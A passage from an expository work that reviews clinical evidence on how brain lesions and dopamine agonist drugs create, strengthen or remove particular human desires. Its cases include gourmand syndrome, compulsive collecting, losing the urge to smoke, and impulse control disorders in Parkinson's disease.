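The men in the cases above came to doctors' attention because of what they had done, so their cases can't show how often the same damage leaves a person's desires unchanged. A few researchers have instead started with a large group of people with brain damage and looked for those who had gained or lost one particular passion. The passions were for things like good food and cigarettes, so the patients had less reason to lie about them than a man facing prison.

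### Gourmand syndrome

Marianne Regard, a neuropsychologist in Zurich, was treating a 48-year-old political journalist after a stroke in the right side of his brain. He couldn't walk at first, but he complained about the hospital food. *Patients savor this brain disorder* (Raloff, 1997) reports that the staff took no notice, since many patients complain about the food, until Regard asked him to keep a diary of his thoughts, which were largely about eating. One entry, reprinted in Discover's *Gourmanditis*, mentions sausage with hash browns, risotto, roast lamb and couscous. Before the stroke he "ate what his wife brought to the table", according to The Spokesman-Review's *New Eating Disorder*. Within months he had given up political journalism and become a food columnist.

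Regard then met a businessman who used to prefer a tennis match to a fine dinner. After a haemorrhage deep in the right side of his brain, he couldn't stop talking or writing about food. She and the neurologist Theodor Landis later assessed 723 patients with a known or suspected single brain lesion and published the results in 1997. They used the name gourmand syndrome for a preoccupation with food and a preference for fine eating. Of the 36 patients who had it, 34 had damage towards the front of the right hemisphere, according to the American Academy of Neurology's *Gourmand Syndrome*. Accounts differ on whether the 36 include the journalist and the businessman, but either way about one patient in twenty had the syndrome.

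These patients wanted better food rather than simply more of it, and none became overweight. They enjoyed shopping, cooking and the rituals of dining, and their tastes varied too much to come from a craving for salt or sugar. Walter Koroshetz, a stroke specialist who was not involved in the research, told The Spokesman-Review that most eating disorders after brain damage involve ravenous eating, often with heightened sexuality and anger. The gourmands' interest seemed more wilful and intellectual to him.

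None of the patients wanted a cure. Regard said patients told her, "I got a good thing out of this whole business". In Frankfurt's terms they were willing addicts, unlike George, who kept thinking he should leave the casino. Their goals appear to have changed in all three senses, since they pursued fine food, craved it and were glad they did.

Most of the patients had other symptoms at first, including poor spatial memory and weaker impulse control. Raloff reports that these problems largely disappeared over eight years of follow-up, but the passion for food remained. This is good evidence against weakened control as the explanation, because a passion that depended on poor self-control should have faded as self-control returned. The evidence that intellect was spared is much weaker. Spatial memory largely recovered, and the journalist could still write for a living in his second career, but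 none of these accounts includes scores on IQ or reasoning tests.

### A new desire or a lost brake

Landis thought the damage had removed a control that normally holds back the full enjoyment of food. He compared the gourmands with teetotallers who become alcoholics after a brain injury, and suggested that people may have tendencies nobody suspects until they lose part of their impulse control. But he also told The Spokesman-Review that he and Regard had asked about the patients' earlier eating habits and had not found them to be "latent fine eaters".

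If so, the gourmands don't fit the released-desire reading very well. Unlike the artist who had reportedly molested his son decades before his illness, the journalist doesn't seem to have had an earlier desire to hold back. On Landis's account, the brake suppressed a capacity for enjoyment that he had never used. But damage can only bring out a desire that the brain was already capable of, so if an unused capacity counts as an old desire, hardly any desire could be new. It seems more natural to say that the journalist acquired a desire, perhaps through the loss of a brake.

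A more serious alternative is that the damage strengthened a desire the patient already had. Almost everyone would rather eat a good meal than a bad one, and a much stronger version of that preference might amount to a passion. Regard leans toward this view, describing the syndrome as a refined addiction in people who were "craving for a better state of being". A psychological hedonist would go further and say that the journalist had always wanted pleasure and had merely found a new source of it.

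Loss of inhibition also fails to explain one of Landis's examples, alcoholics who suddenly stopped drinking after a stroke. It might explain the teetotallers he mentioned who took up drinking, but it is hard to see how it could make a drinker lose interest.

### A food critic and a boy with epilepsy

*Taste and olfactory status in a gourmand with a right amygdala lesion* (Gallo, Gámiz and colleagues, 2014) describes the most thoroughly tested gourmand, a Spanish pathologist known as RG. He was a marathon runner until, at 42, he lost interest in running and took up gastronomy. He bought every restaurant guide he could find and drove abroad just to have dinner. Until then he had thought the best food was his mother's, and his wife confirmed that the change was sudden. At 46 he began to smell his mother's cooking when there was none. A scan showed a tumour pressing on his right temporal lobe,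 and surgeons removed it. He remained passionate about food after the operation, and within a year he was reviewing restaurants alongside his hospital work. He eventually gained 50 kg, unlike any of Regard's patients.

When RG was 58, doctors used focused radiation to treat remaining tumour tissue that was pressing on the inner side of the temporal lobe. He extended his trip for the treatment so that he could visit good restaurants before and after it. A month later he found their food boring.

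The timing is much less convincing here than in the case of the schoolteacher, whose desire came and went with his tumour. Removing this man's main tumour didn't end the passion, and the tissue that doctors later treated was tiny, shrinking from about 3.5 mm to 2.5 mm across. The damage to his right amygdala outlasted the passion, so that damage alone can't have sustained it. His emotions also became blunted after the radiation, and his wife said he seemed a different person. His loss of interest in food might therefore have been part of a wider apathy, although he noticed no change in his feelings about art or music. The passion may also have been unrelated to the tumour, since many healthy people give up running in their forties and become interested in restaurants.

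Gallo, Edmund Rolls and their colleagues tested RG 16 months after the radiation to find out whether food tasted different to him. He could detect sweet, salty, bitter and sour at normal or lower than normal concentrations, and his sense of smell was roughly normal. He disliked salty solutions less than colleagues of his own age did, but nothing gave him unusual pleasure. His one striking deficit was in recognising disgust. He identified four of ten disgusted faces, while four fellow pathologists averaged just over seven. On a harder version he scored 3 out of 20 and they averaged about 18. He recognised fear, anger, happiness, sadness and surprise normally.

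RG had already lost his passion for food when he took these tests, yet he still couldn't recognise disgust, so that deficit can't be sufficient for the syndrome. A weakened sense of disgust could still conceivably make a person more adventurous about food. RG's normal taste results don't show how food tasted to him when he was a gourmand, because he was tested after the passion had gone.

RG's intellect is the best documented of any gourmand's. He performed normally on a broad battery of neuropsychological tests, but scored lower on recognising objects from their outlines, total output on a test of attention, and the Stroop test. He reported no memory problems and continued to do well in his profession. This is fairly good evidence that his intellect was spared, though the lower Stroop score makes weakened control harder to rule out, and he took the tests after the passion had ended.

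*"Gourmand syndrome" in a child with pharmacoresistant epilepsy* (Kurian and colleagues, 2008) reports the syndrome in a ten-year-old boy. He had a haemorrhage in the right side of his brain as a newborn, but his preoccupation with preparing and eating good food began only at about eight, when he started having seizures that drugs couldn't control. He preferred cooking for himself to eating fast food. The long gap suggests that the seizures mattered more than the old injury, and a commentary on the case, *Gourmand Syndrome in a Child with Epilepsy*, adds that such eating changes may reverse once doctors control the epilepsy. The boy is a poor example of spared intellect because he had deficits in visuospatial memory, tended to overlook one side of space, and sometimes filled gaps in his memory with invented events.

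Doctors have since applied the label more loosely. *Gourmand-Like Syndrome With Sugar Preference Following Parieto-Occipital Metastasis* (Bansal, Verma and Gupta, 2026) uses it for a patient with dementia who craved sugar after cancer spread to the left side of the brain. That craving has little in common with the journalist's interest in cooking and restaurants.

### Compulsive collecting

*A neural basis for collecting behaviour in humans* (Anderson, Damasio and Damasio, 2005) describes patients with a passion for collecting objects that did not benefit them. The researchers studied 86 people with damage confined to particular parts of the cerebral hemispheres. None had a history of psychiatric disease or abnormal collecting. A close relative of each person filled in a standard questionnaire about how the person acquired things and whether they could throw them away.

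Thirteen of the 86 patients had become abnormal collectors. They accumulated huge quantities of useless objects and carried on despite the obvious harm and other people's attempts to stop them. Scientific American mentions junk mail, spoiled food and broken appliances. High-resolution scans showed that all 13 had damage to the mesial frontal region, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes where the two hemispheres face each other. Most of the deeper structures that drive hoarding in rodents were undamaged.

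Anderson and colleagues proposed that these deeper structures produce an urge to acquire things in everyone, and that the mesial frontal region normally adjusts the urge to circumstances. On this view the patients had lost a restraint on a desire, much as Landis thought the gourmands had. The idea is more persuasive here because one patient showed the same tendency before her surgery, which seems to have strengthened it. *Collecting Gone Amuck* (Medical Economics, 2009) quotes the history of this patient, a 70-year-old retired bank clerk. Her husband said she had always been reluctant to throw away anything that might be useful, though never enough to cause trouble. After surgeons removed a tumour from above her eye sockets, she filled the house and ordered so many unneeded clothes by post that he was kept busy intercepting the parcels and sending them back.

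The questionnaire records behaviour, and relatives are better placed than the patients to notice a house full of junk, but it can't establish what the patients felt. Some might have wanted the objects, and others might have been unable to decide what to throw out. Scientific American reports that the collectors would not let anybody discard their things, which suggests that they valued them, since someone who had merely failed to clear up might have welcomed help.

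Most of this collecting was indiscriminate, so it isn't clear that the patients had acquired a specific goal. But one patient, described in *Forced collectionism after orbitofrontal damage*, collected only household electrical appliances, and did so in a planned way, after damage to the underside and tips of both frontal lobes. The doctors still called the collecting involuntary and irrepressible. This patient evidently had a specific goal and could pursue it competently, but may not have endorsed it.

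This series provides better evidence about intellect than the case reports do. The collectors and the other brain-damaged patients did not differ on tests of executive function or the ability to form new memories. Medical Economics reports that they also scored alike on standard tests of intellectual ability, and Scientific American describes the collectors' intelligence and reasoning as average. A low IQ therefore doesn't explain why these 13 patients hoarded and the others did not. But both groups had brain damage, so comparing them can't rule out that both had declined, and a study with only 13 collectors could easily have missed a moderate difference.

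### Losing the urge to smoke

In 2007 Nasir Naqvi, Antoine Bechara and colleagues published a study of smokers that resembles Landis's story of the drinkers who stopped. They studied the insula, a fold of cortex hidden beneath the side of the brain that helps represent the state of the body. Brain scans had linked its activity to cravings. In a register of neurological patients in Iowa, they found 69 people who had been smoking more than five cigarettes a day when their brain damage occurred. The damage included the insula in 19 of them and was elsewhere in the other 50. Both groups had smoked an average of 27 cigarettes a day for about 27 years.

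Thirteen of the 19 people with insula damage later quit, as did 19 of the other 50, according to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2007). Once the researchers allowed for lesion size, the difference could have been due to chance. Quitting is also a poor measure of desire, because a stroke may frighten a person into giving up cigarettes he still wants. The researchers therefore asked everyone who had quit about the experience, and counted the addiction as gone only if the person had stopped within a day of the injury, found it easy, never started again and felt no urge to smoke since.

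By that standard, 12 of the 13 quitters with insula damage had lost the addiction, compared with 4 of the 19 quitters without it. Nora Volkow, who directed the US institute for research on drug abuse, announced that smokers with insula lesions were "136 times more likely" to lose the addiction. This misdescribes the result, which was a ratio of odds among people who had quit. The odds were 12 to 1 in one group and 4 to 15 in the other, so the simple odds ratio is

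(12 ÷ 1) / (4 ÷ 15) = 45,

and a statistical model that allowed for lesion size raised it to 136. In terms of probability, 92% of one group and 21% of the other had lost the addiction, so it was a little over four times as likely. Counting all 69 smokers, including those who never quit, the figures are 12 of 19 (63%) and 4 of 50 (8%), which makes it about eight times as likely. That is still a very large effect.

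One of the 12 had smoked over 40 unfiltered cigarettes a day and had never tried or intended to stop. After a stroke damaged his left insula, he said his "body forgot the urge to smoke". He asked to change hospital rooms because his roommate smelled of cigarettes. Even smoking in his dreams, which he used to enjoy, now disgusted him.

This man's desire to smoke seems to have changed. Disinhibition is a less plausible explanation for his loss than for anything the schoolteacher or the gamblers did, because a smoker whose self-control has failed should smoke more. He had also been content to smoke, so he was not an unwilling addict who could finally quit.

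None of the patients who lost their addiction to cigarettes reported eating less or enjoying food less, which is evidence against a general loss of desire as the explanation. *The insula in nicotine use disorder* reports that inactivating the insula in rats also reduced their efforts to get nicotine without affecting their behaviour towards food. The separation between the two desires may be less complete in people. *Lesions involving the insula are associated with reduced appetite and weight loss* describes a woman in her early thirties who lost her appetite, and found that food tasted different, almost immediately after a stroke in the right insula and the neighbouring basal ganglia.

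It is less clear whether the smokers lost a final goal. Naqvi and colleagues suggested that smokers rely on the insula to anticipate the bodily effects of a cigarette, including the pleasant sensation in the airways and the relief from withdrawal. A man who smokes for those effects and stops expecting them has lost a reason to smoke, but he still wants comfort and pleasure as much as before. Someone who smokes for the sake of smoking would have lost a final goal. The man who came to find the smell disgusting had acquired an aversion, which goes beyond ceasing to expect relief.

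On average, more than eight years had passed since the damage when the patients described how they had quit, so they may have remembered quitting as simpler than it was. Later researchers avoided much of this problem by following patients from the time of the stroke. Among 156 smokers hospitalized with a stroke, those with insula damage were more likely to have stayed off cigarettes for three months, and they had fewer cravings and withdrawal symptoms. Other regions are also involved. In *Disruption of Cigarette Smoking Addiction After Dorsal Striatum Damage*, Jing and colleagues (2021) compared 11 smokers with damage to the upper striatum with 20 who had strokes elsewhere, and found a strong association between striatal damage and loss of the addiction.

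### Similar damage, different outcomes

A single patient can show that a passion may appear or vanish after brain damage. To find out how much the location of the damage matters, researchers also need to study people with similar damage whose passions didn't change, and people whose passions changed after damage elsewhere in the brain.

| Change | People studied | People who changed | Of these, damage in the suspected region | Same region damaged, no change |
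|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passion for fine food | 723 | 36 | 34 | Some, number not given |
| Compulsive collecting | 86 | 13 | 13 | None, according to Medical Economics |
| Loss of the urge to smoke | 69 | 16 | 12 | 7 |

The gourmand study is widely quoted for the finding that 34 of the 36 gourmand patients (94%) had right anterior damage. The chance that right anterior damage will turn someone into a gourmand is a different figure, and it might be quite low. If, for illustration, 200 of the study's 723 patients had damage there, 34 of those 200 (17%) would have become gourmands, compared with two of the other 523 (0.4%). Location would matter a great deal, yet most patients with right anterior damage would have kept their old attitude to food. The American Academy of Neurology says only that not everyone with such a lesion develops the syndrome. Regard had also seen two right-sided cases before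 she began screening, so she may have looked harder for the syndrome in patients with right-sided damage.

The collecting result is suspiciously perfect by comparison. Medical Economics, a business magazine for doctors, states that no non-collector had mesial frontal damage, but it also miscounts the sample as 87. Discover's *What Quirk of the Brain Turns People Into Compulsive Hoarders?* says only that the non-collectors' damage was scattered throughout the brain. The result is more credible because Anderson and colleagues predicted the region before they tested it.

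The smokers provide the most informative comparison. Seven of the 19 with insula damage stayed addicted, so the damage doesn't guarantee the change. Four of the 50 with damage elsewhere lost the addiction, so a smoker who loses the craving may not have insula damage.

Joutsa, Moussawi and colleagues (2022), in *Brain lesions disrupting addiction map to a common human brain circuit*, asked whether lesions in many different places might end the addiction by affecting the same brain circuit. They combined 67 of the Iowa smokers with 62 from Rochester, New York. Of these 129, 34 had lost the addiction by the same four criteria, 69 were still smoking, and 26 had quit in the ordinary way. Damage at no single point in the brain reliably predicted who would lose the addiction, but lesion network mapping showed that the lesions that ended it tended to be connected to the insula, the upper cingulate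 cortex and the outer surface of the frontal lobes. The pattern was similar in Iowa and Rochester.

Unlike the work on acquired paedophilia, this study included a comparison with patients whose lesions had not produced the change, so connections common to all lesions should largely have cancelled out. The researchers also mapped lesions in 186 veterans with head injuries and found a similar pattern for low scores on a questionnaire about traits that predispose people to alcoholism. Maps for 37 other psychological measures did not match. However, the questionnaire doesn't measure drinking itself. Most of the Iowa patients had also been in the 2007 study, so only the Rochester half tested the finding in a new group.

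Joutsa and colleagues had cognitive scores for 57 of the smokers, all from after the damage. Those who had lost the addiction did not differ significantly from those who kept smoking in IQ, executive function, working memory or verbal comprehension. As with the collectors, the study compared two groups of people with brain damage, and could not show whether either group had declined from its earlier level.

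## Surveys and cohorts of patients who gamble, shop or seek sex on dopamine agonists

The effects of dopamine agonists on desire are easier to study than those of a stroke. Thousands of people take the drugs, doctors record the doses, and researchers can see whether a new passion goes away when a patient stops, whereas a stroke cannot be undone. Some patients on these drugs develop an impulse control disorder, which means harmful gambling, sexual behaviour, buying or eating that they repeatedly fail to resist. Derrick and George, the two gamblers with Parkinson's disease, are examples. Surveys and long-term studies show how often this happens and help separate the effects of the drug from those of the disease and the patient's history.

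### The DOMINION survey

The psychiatrist Daniel Weintraub and colleagues published the best-known survey, DOMINION, in 2010. They interviewed 3,090 people with Parkinson's disease at 46 specialist clinics in the United States and Canada. According to NEJM Clinician, they chose these people at random from patients attending scheduled visits. Everyone had been on Parkinson's medication for at least a year, and the researchers excluded people with dementia. About two-thirds of the participants were taking a dopamine agonist. Most of the others took levodopa, an older drug that the brain converts into dopamine.

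MDedge's *Dopa Therapy May Up Impulse Disorders in PD* gives the results that Weintraub presented at a conference in 2008.

| Current disorder | Taking an agonist | Not taking one | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | 17% | 7% | 2.72 |
| Gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% | 2.15 |
| Sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% | 2.59 |
| Buying | 7.2% | 2.9% | 2.53 |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% | 3.34 |

The gambling rate in the published article was higher, at 5% of the sample, probably because it also included patients whose problem gambling fell short of the full diagnosis.

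In terms of probability rather than odds, patients on an agonist were about 2.4 times as likely to have a disorder as those not taking one, a difference of ten people in every hundred. Of the patients on an agonist, 83 in every hundred had none of the four disorders. Among patients with a disorder, 36% had at least two.

Surveying each patient once can't establish that the gambling began after the prescription. Age doesn't explain the higher risk on agonists. Doctors tend to give them to younger patients, and patients aged 65 or under had more than twice the odds of a disorder, but the odds ratio for agonists was still 2.76 after Weintraub and colleagues adjusted for age and several other risk factors. Levodopa seems much less risky. About 7% of patients taking it without an agonist had a disorder, compared with 14% of those on an agonist without levodopa and 18% of those on both.

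Boehringer Ingelheim, which makes the agonist pramipexole, paid for the survey. The company had no obvious interest in a high rate, so its funding probably did not bias the main result. It had more to gain from the finding that pramipexole (18%) was about as risky as its competitors ropinirole (16%) and pergolide (22%, from only 50 patients).

The true rates may be higher, since patients often hide these disorders. MDedge also describes a study by the neurologist Howard Weiss, who found a current or past disorder in 23 of 165 patients at ordinary neurology practices. Only ten of the 23 cases were known before the study, and 12 of the diagnoses depended on information from a relative. One man said he didn't gamble and so had no reason to go to the race track, but his daughter reported that he was spending large sums there. A churchgoer who said she didn't believe in gambling was spending $200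 a week on lottery tickets, which she compared to a magnet. She may have been an unwilling addict in Frankfurt's sense, or she may never have thought of lottery tickets as gambling.

### Five years of follow-up

The neurologist Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues recruited 411 people who had had Parkinson's disease for five years or less from eight French hospitals. Specialists interviewed them every year for up to five years. At the start, 306 had no impulse control disorder. Corvol (2019) estimated in *Data from: Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* that 46% of these 306 developed one within five years. The estimate was 52% for those who had ever taken an agonist and 12% for those who never had.

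These percentages are estimates because the average patient had only 3.3 years of follow-up. In all, 94 of the 306 (31%) developed a disorder while the researchers were watching. American Academy of Neurology's *Half of Those on Parkinson's Drugs May Develop Impulse Control Problems* (2018) also gives the yearly rates, which were 119 new cases per 1,000 person-years among agonist users and 26 among people who had never used one. If a yearly rate *r* stays constant, the proportion affected after *t* years is

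1 − e<sup>−*rt*</sup>.

With *t* = 5, this gives 45% for users and 12% for never-users, close to the study's own figures. The estimate for never-users is much less certain because it rests on 46 people, only four of whom developed a disorder. The true figure could plausibly lie between 5% and 30%.

Corvol's 52% is three times DOMINION's 17%, but DOMINION counted only people who had a disorder on the day of the interview, whereas Corvol counted everyone who developed one over five years, including those who later recovered. Corvol's threshold was probably lower too, since the researchers relied on a single item of a standard Parkinson's rating scale, according to MDedge's *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson's patients may be higher than thought*. Their patients were also fairly young, averaging 62. The French health ministry and drug agency paid for Corvol's study, so no manufacturer had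 a stake in the result.

Higher average doses and longer treatment were each associated with more disorders, even after the researchers adjusted for the other, which supports the idea that the drug causes them. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, a Spanish study of 613 patients, also found more disorders at higher agonist doses. But *Impulse control and correlation to dopamine agonist serum concentrations* found that symptoms rose with the dose of ropinirole but not of pramipexole. Doctors often cut the dose once a patient gets into trouble, which could hide an effect of dose in any study that measures dose and behaviour on the same day.

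In the French study, pramipexole and ropinirole carried the highest risk. Both drugs bind strongly to the D3 dopamine receptor, which is common in brain circuits for reward. *Impulse control disorders and use of dopamine agonists in early onset Parkinson's disease* (Turcano, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this could explain why impulse control disorders are much more common with agonists than with levodopa. The United States approved another agonist, tavapadon, in September, according to *FDA Approves Tavapadon for the Treatment of Parkinson Disease* (Ciccone, 2026). Tavapadon mainly stimulates other dopamine receptors, so it may eventually provide a test of that explanation.

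### After the drug stops

George's urge to gamble vanished in two days, but most patients seem to recover more slowly. Corvol and colleagues followed 30 people with a disorder who stopped their agonist, and half no longer had the disorder after a year. At the Mayo Clinic, Turcano and colleagues reviewed the records of 831 people whose Parkinson's disease began by age 50. Sixty had developed a disorder on an agonist. Doctors reduced the dose for 40 of them, and all 40 improved or recovered. Marín-Lahoz, Pagonabarraga and colleagues (2018), in *Parkinson's Disease*, cite earlier studies in which 13% to 39% of patients did not improve after stopping the drug.

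Some of the patients who stopped might have improved anyway. Baig, Kelly and colleagues (2019), in *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease and RBD*, interviewed 28 Oxford patients twice, usually a little over a year apart. All had a full disorder or milder symptoms of one. Half had improved by the second interview, though only one had given up an agonist in the meantime. Improving isn't the same as recovering, so this doesn't refute the French result. But the 30 French patients had no comparison group, so it is hard to say how much of their recovery was due to stopping the drug.

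The Oxford interviews also help distinguish desire from behaviour. Some patients still felt the urges but did less harm, because they and their families had found ways to cope, such as controlling the money. A study that counted only debts would have recorded these people as recovered, even though their urges remained.

Patients may also have strong reasons to stay on the drug. In a *Neurology Today* article reprinted by Our Parkinson's Place (2018), the neurologist Melissa Nirenberg warns that withdrawal can cause anxiety, depression, fatigue and suicidal thoughts. A patient who refuses to stop taking the drug therefore doesn't necessarily endorse his gambling.

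### Separating the drug from the disease

Impulse control disorders were no more common in 168 people with diagnosed but not yet treated Parkinson's disease than in 143 healthy people, according to a comparison described in Psychiatric Times. Untreated patients provide the most direct test of whether the disease, which damages the brain's dopamine system, can cause these disorders without a drug.

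*The range and nature of non-motor symptoms in drug-naive Parkinson's disease patients* cites one study in which 18.5% of untreated patients had at least one impulse control symptom, slightly more than the 17% DOMINION found in people taking an agonist. The 18.5% includes obsessive hobbies, however, and comes from a screening questionnaire, which picks up much milder behaviour than an interview does. The paper also cites a study in which 18 of 103 untreated patients screened positive, about the same proportion as among healthy people, and none of the 18 met the criteria for a disorder.

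The Oxford study shows how much screening and diagnosis can differ. Of 295 people without Parkinson's disease, 61 (21%) screened positive. Baig and colleagues interviewed 32 of them and found only two with a disorder, both compulsive eaters. They also studied 102 people with REM sleep behaviour disorder, in which sleepers act out their dreams. This condition often precedes Parkinson's disease by years. Only one of the 102 had an impulse control disorder, and it was long-standing. So the early stages of Parkinson's disease don't seem to be enough to cause an impulse control disorder.

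If the drug is responsible, people who take it for other conditions should also be affected. Doctors prescribe agonists for restless legs syndrome, an irresistible need to move the legs, usually at lower doses than for Parkinson's disease. The British guidance body NICE estimates that between 6% and 17% of these patients develop impulsive behaviour, according to the BBC's *Doctors didn't warn women of 'risky sex' drug urges*. Nirenberg says doctors have also seen it, even at low doses, in patients with pituitary tumours, including prolactinomas, which are benign tumours that produce too much of the hormone prolactin. A prolactinoma can suppress sex drive, and successful treatment restores it, so new gambling in such a patient is better evidence of a drug effect than new sexual interest.

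Aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, only partially stimulates dopamine receptors. In 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration warned that it could cause uncontrollable urges to gamble, eat, shop and have sex. The warning extends the pattern to people with no movement disorder, but the evidence is weaker because it comes mainly from case reports. Some people also take aripiprazole for bipolar disorder, in which mania alone can lead to reckless spending and sex.

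The combined evidence that agonists cause these disorders is strong. Parkinson's disease may still make people more vulnerable to the drugs, because it depletes dopamine unevenly across the striatum.

### Whether intellect is spared

DOMINION excluded people with dementia, but this shows only that its patients were not grossly impaired. *Impulse Control Disorder in Parkinson's Disease* (Martini, Dal Lago and colleagues, 2018) provides a much better test. It pooled 25 studies that compared a total of 625 medicated patients who had an impulse control disorder with 938 medicated patients who did not. It left out studies that included people with dementia and ignored scores from brief screening tests such as the Mini-Mental State Examination. To combine results from different tests, it expressed each difference between the groups in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores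 spread.

Patients with a disorder did worse on set-shifting, the ability to switch between rules, by about half a standard deviation. Most of the studies measured this by asking people to join numbers and letters in alternating order as fast as they could. These patients also did worse at decisions about rewards, by 0.42 standard deviations. Martini and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in reasoning, memory, attention, language, spatial ability, verbal fluency or inhibition.

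The absence of a significant difference doesn't show that the groups were equal. In fact, patients with a disorder had slightly worse average scores in every one of these areas. The reasoning tests were versions of Raven's matrices, which measure fluid intelligence. The gap there was 0.21 standard deviations. An IQ scale has a standard deviation of 15, so this is equivalent to about

0.21 × 15 ≈ 3 points.

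The 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 points worse to 2 points better. A gap of 3 points could hardly explain why someone starts gambling away his savings, but the true gap could be somewhat larger. The data come from only five studies and 293 people.

Some of the other results depended on individual studies. The gap in reward decisions was no longer significant when Martini and colleagues removed any one of four studies, and removing a single study could make the gap in working memory, attention or inhibition significant. Only two of the 25 studies reported that the testers did not know which patients had a disorder.

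The result on reward decisions is also difficult to interpret. Some of the studies used the Iowa Gambling Task, in which low scores can reflect a taste for big wins. Two used a questionnaire in which people choose between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later. Neither choice is incorrect, and someone who prefers the money now may be able to calculate what he is giving up. Part of this apparent cognitive deficit might therefore be the change in desire that the researchers were trying to explain.

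As with the collectors and the smokers, these comparisons can't rule out that both groups had declined. In the Mayo Clinic records, eight of the 60 patients with an impulse control disorder (13%) later developed dementia, compared with 23 of the other 771 (3%). Turcano and colleagues didn't know how long each person had been ill, so the first group may have had the disease for longer. It is also possible that a few of these patients were already in the early stages of dementia when they began to gamble or overspend.

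Still, these are the best cognitive data on any group of patients considered so far. They suggest that a typical patient with one of these disorders reasons and remembers about as well as other people with Parkinson's disease, but is somewhat slower to switch between rules.

### Impulsiveness and severity

These patients might gamble or overspend because their control has weakened, without any change in what they want. Martini and colleagues found that patients with a disorder rated themselves 0.79 standard deviations more impulsive than other patients did. On tests that required people to hold back a response, the difference was only 0.23 and not significant. The self-ratings are hard to interpret because people who have just lost their savings gambling will probably call themselves impulsive whatever the cause.

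Marín-Lahoz and colleagues studied 100 consecutive outpatients in Barcelona, leaving out anyone with dementia or an already known disorder. Interviews identified an impulse control disorder in 31 of them. All 100 filled in a questionnaire about impulsiveness and took a computer test in which they had to press a key for every letter except X. Patients with and without a disorder rated themselves about equally impulsive, and both groups wrongly pressed the key for about 38% of the Xs. But 84% of the patients with a disorder were taking an agonist, compared with 59% of the others.

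Among the 31, the more impulsive patients had more severe disorders, and each of the two measures predicted severity independently. Marín-Lahoz and colleagues concluded that the drug produces the urge by disturbing the reward system, while impulsiveness determines how far the patient gives in to it. Of the five readings, a new or strengthened desire would explain why the disorder begins, and weak control would explain why it harms some patients much more than others.

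This account fits the weak results for inhibition in the larger analysis, but 31 patients are too few to rule out a moderate difference in self-rated impulsiveness. None of the 31 was a gambler, and gamblers may well be more impulsive than people who tidy or overeat. Excluding known cases also removed the patients whose behaviour had been bad enough for a doctor to notice.

Impulsiveness seems separate from intellect in Parkinson's disease. *Trait Impulsivity Is Independent of Mild Cognitive Impairment in a Parkinson's Disease Cohort* compared 113 Australian patients who had mild cognitive impairment with 189 who did not. The impaired group scored lower in every cognitive area but rated themselves no more impulsive. These self-ratings may be less accurate in people with cognitive impairment.

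### Why one patient gambles and another shops

The desires patients develop on dopamine agonists often match their sex, family or past, though there would be no particular reason for this if the drugs simply planted new desires. Half of the 40 men with a disorder in the Mayo Clinic records had compulsive sexual behaviour, compared with three of the 20 women. Compulsive gambling, shopping and eating were each more common among the women, but with so few women those differences could be due to chance. Turcano and colleagues think the difference in sexual behaviour probably mirrors one in the general population.

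A patient's sex has a less consistent influence on whether they develop any disorder at all. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder in the Luxembourg Parkinson Cohort*, found no effect among 470 patients. *Dopamine genetic risk score predicts impulse control behaviors in Parkinson's disease* found that men taking an agonist had roughly twice the odds that women did. Most of the studies, including DOMINION, found younger patients more vulnerable.

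Personal and family history are also associated with these disorders. In DOMINION, patients who reported a family history of gambling problems had 2.2 times the odds of a disorder. In the Spanish study, patients with a disorder were more likely to have had one before and to have been impulsive before they fell ill. In Barcelona, only one of the 18 patients who had never drunk regularly and did not smoke had a disorder. These findings suggest that the drug acts on existing differences between people, but they don't show that a particular patient already had the desire that later became excessive.

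Baig and colleagues asked patients about their earlier habits. Of the 29 patients with milder symptoms, at least 13 said the drug had exaggerated something they had long done. Binge eating was the most common example, and 10 of the 17 binge eaters had tended to do it before their diagnosis, often under stress. Only two of the nine patients with a full disorder described similar behaviour before the disease, and the others would call theirs new or out of character.

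The milder cases appear to be strengthened desires and most of the severe ones new, but there were only nine patients. Someone who used to buy an occasional lottery ticket and has now lost £80,000 might reasonably call that out of character, even if the drug had only magnified an old taste. A person who is ashamed of his behaviour also has a motive to disown it. The evidence for strengthened desire has a weakness too, because overeating under stress is so common that many people could recall doing it.

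Opportunity probably also matters, though none of these studies measured it directly. The hobbies that became compulsive in Barcelona included tidying, board games, social networking, repairing things and making dolls, all of which a person with Parkinson's disease can do at home. Loneliness may also contribute. One woman in Oxford was socially isolated at her first interview but then joined several community groups, and she believed that joining them had ended her overspending.

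Most of these disorders seem to arise because the drug strengthens desires the patient already had. The drug raises the pull of rewards in general, and the patient's past and surroundings largely determine which reward they pursue. A general increase would also explain why so many patients have more than one disorder. Patients like Derrick, who had never gambled, are more likely to have gained a new desire, but even they usually acquire one of a few very common ones.

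The main exception is punding, in which people sort, tidy or take apart objects for hours without purpose. It is the closest thing in this literature to Bostrom's imagined machine that counts grains of sand, but it is a poor example of spared intellect. Martini and colleagues excluded studies that dealt only with punding or compulsive overuse of medication because both are more common in patients with advanced disease, cognitive impairment and dementia.

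### Testimony and official warnings

The BBC has published accounts from 20 women who took these drugs for restless legs syndrome. "Claire" began going out in the early hours to look for sex with strangers, although she had a partner. She said part of her knew it was wrong, and that the urges disappeared almost as soon as she stopped taking ropinirole. "Sarah", who had previously had no interest in sex, began selling videos of sex acts online. "I knew that the behaviour wasn't me, but I couldn't control it," she told the BBC. Both women sound like unwilling addicts, at least in retrospect. Since Sarah had no earlier interest in sex, it is less natural to say that the drug strengthened her desire, unless her libido had been dormant.

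A few reported changes are stranger. A French court awarded damages to a father of two who said ropinirole had given him compulsive homosexual urges. Another man, with no criminal record, began torturing cats. A 2003 internal report by the manufacturer, GSK, described one man who had sexually assaulted a child and another who had exposed himself in public. The second man's sex drive had already risen before he took ropinirole, and the drug intensified it.

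By March 2026, more than 350 people had contacted the BBC during its year-long investigation, according to BBC News' *Drug warnings review after some patients 'misled' over impulsive behaviour side effects* (2026). Their accounts cannot show how common the disorders are, because people came forward after the drugs had harmed them and nobody counted those who took the same drugs without trouble. The accounts can show what the disorders are like and prompt someone to check the official figures.

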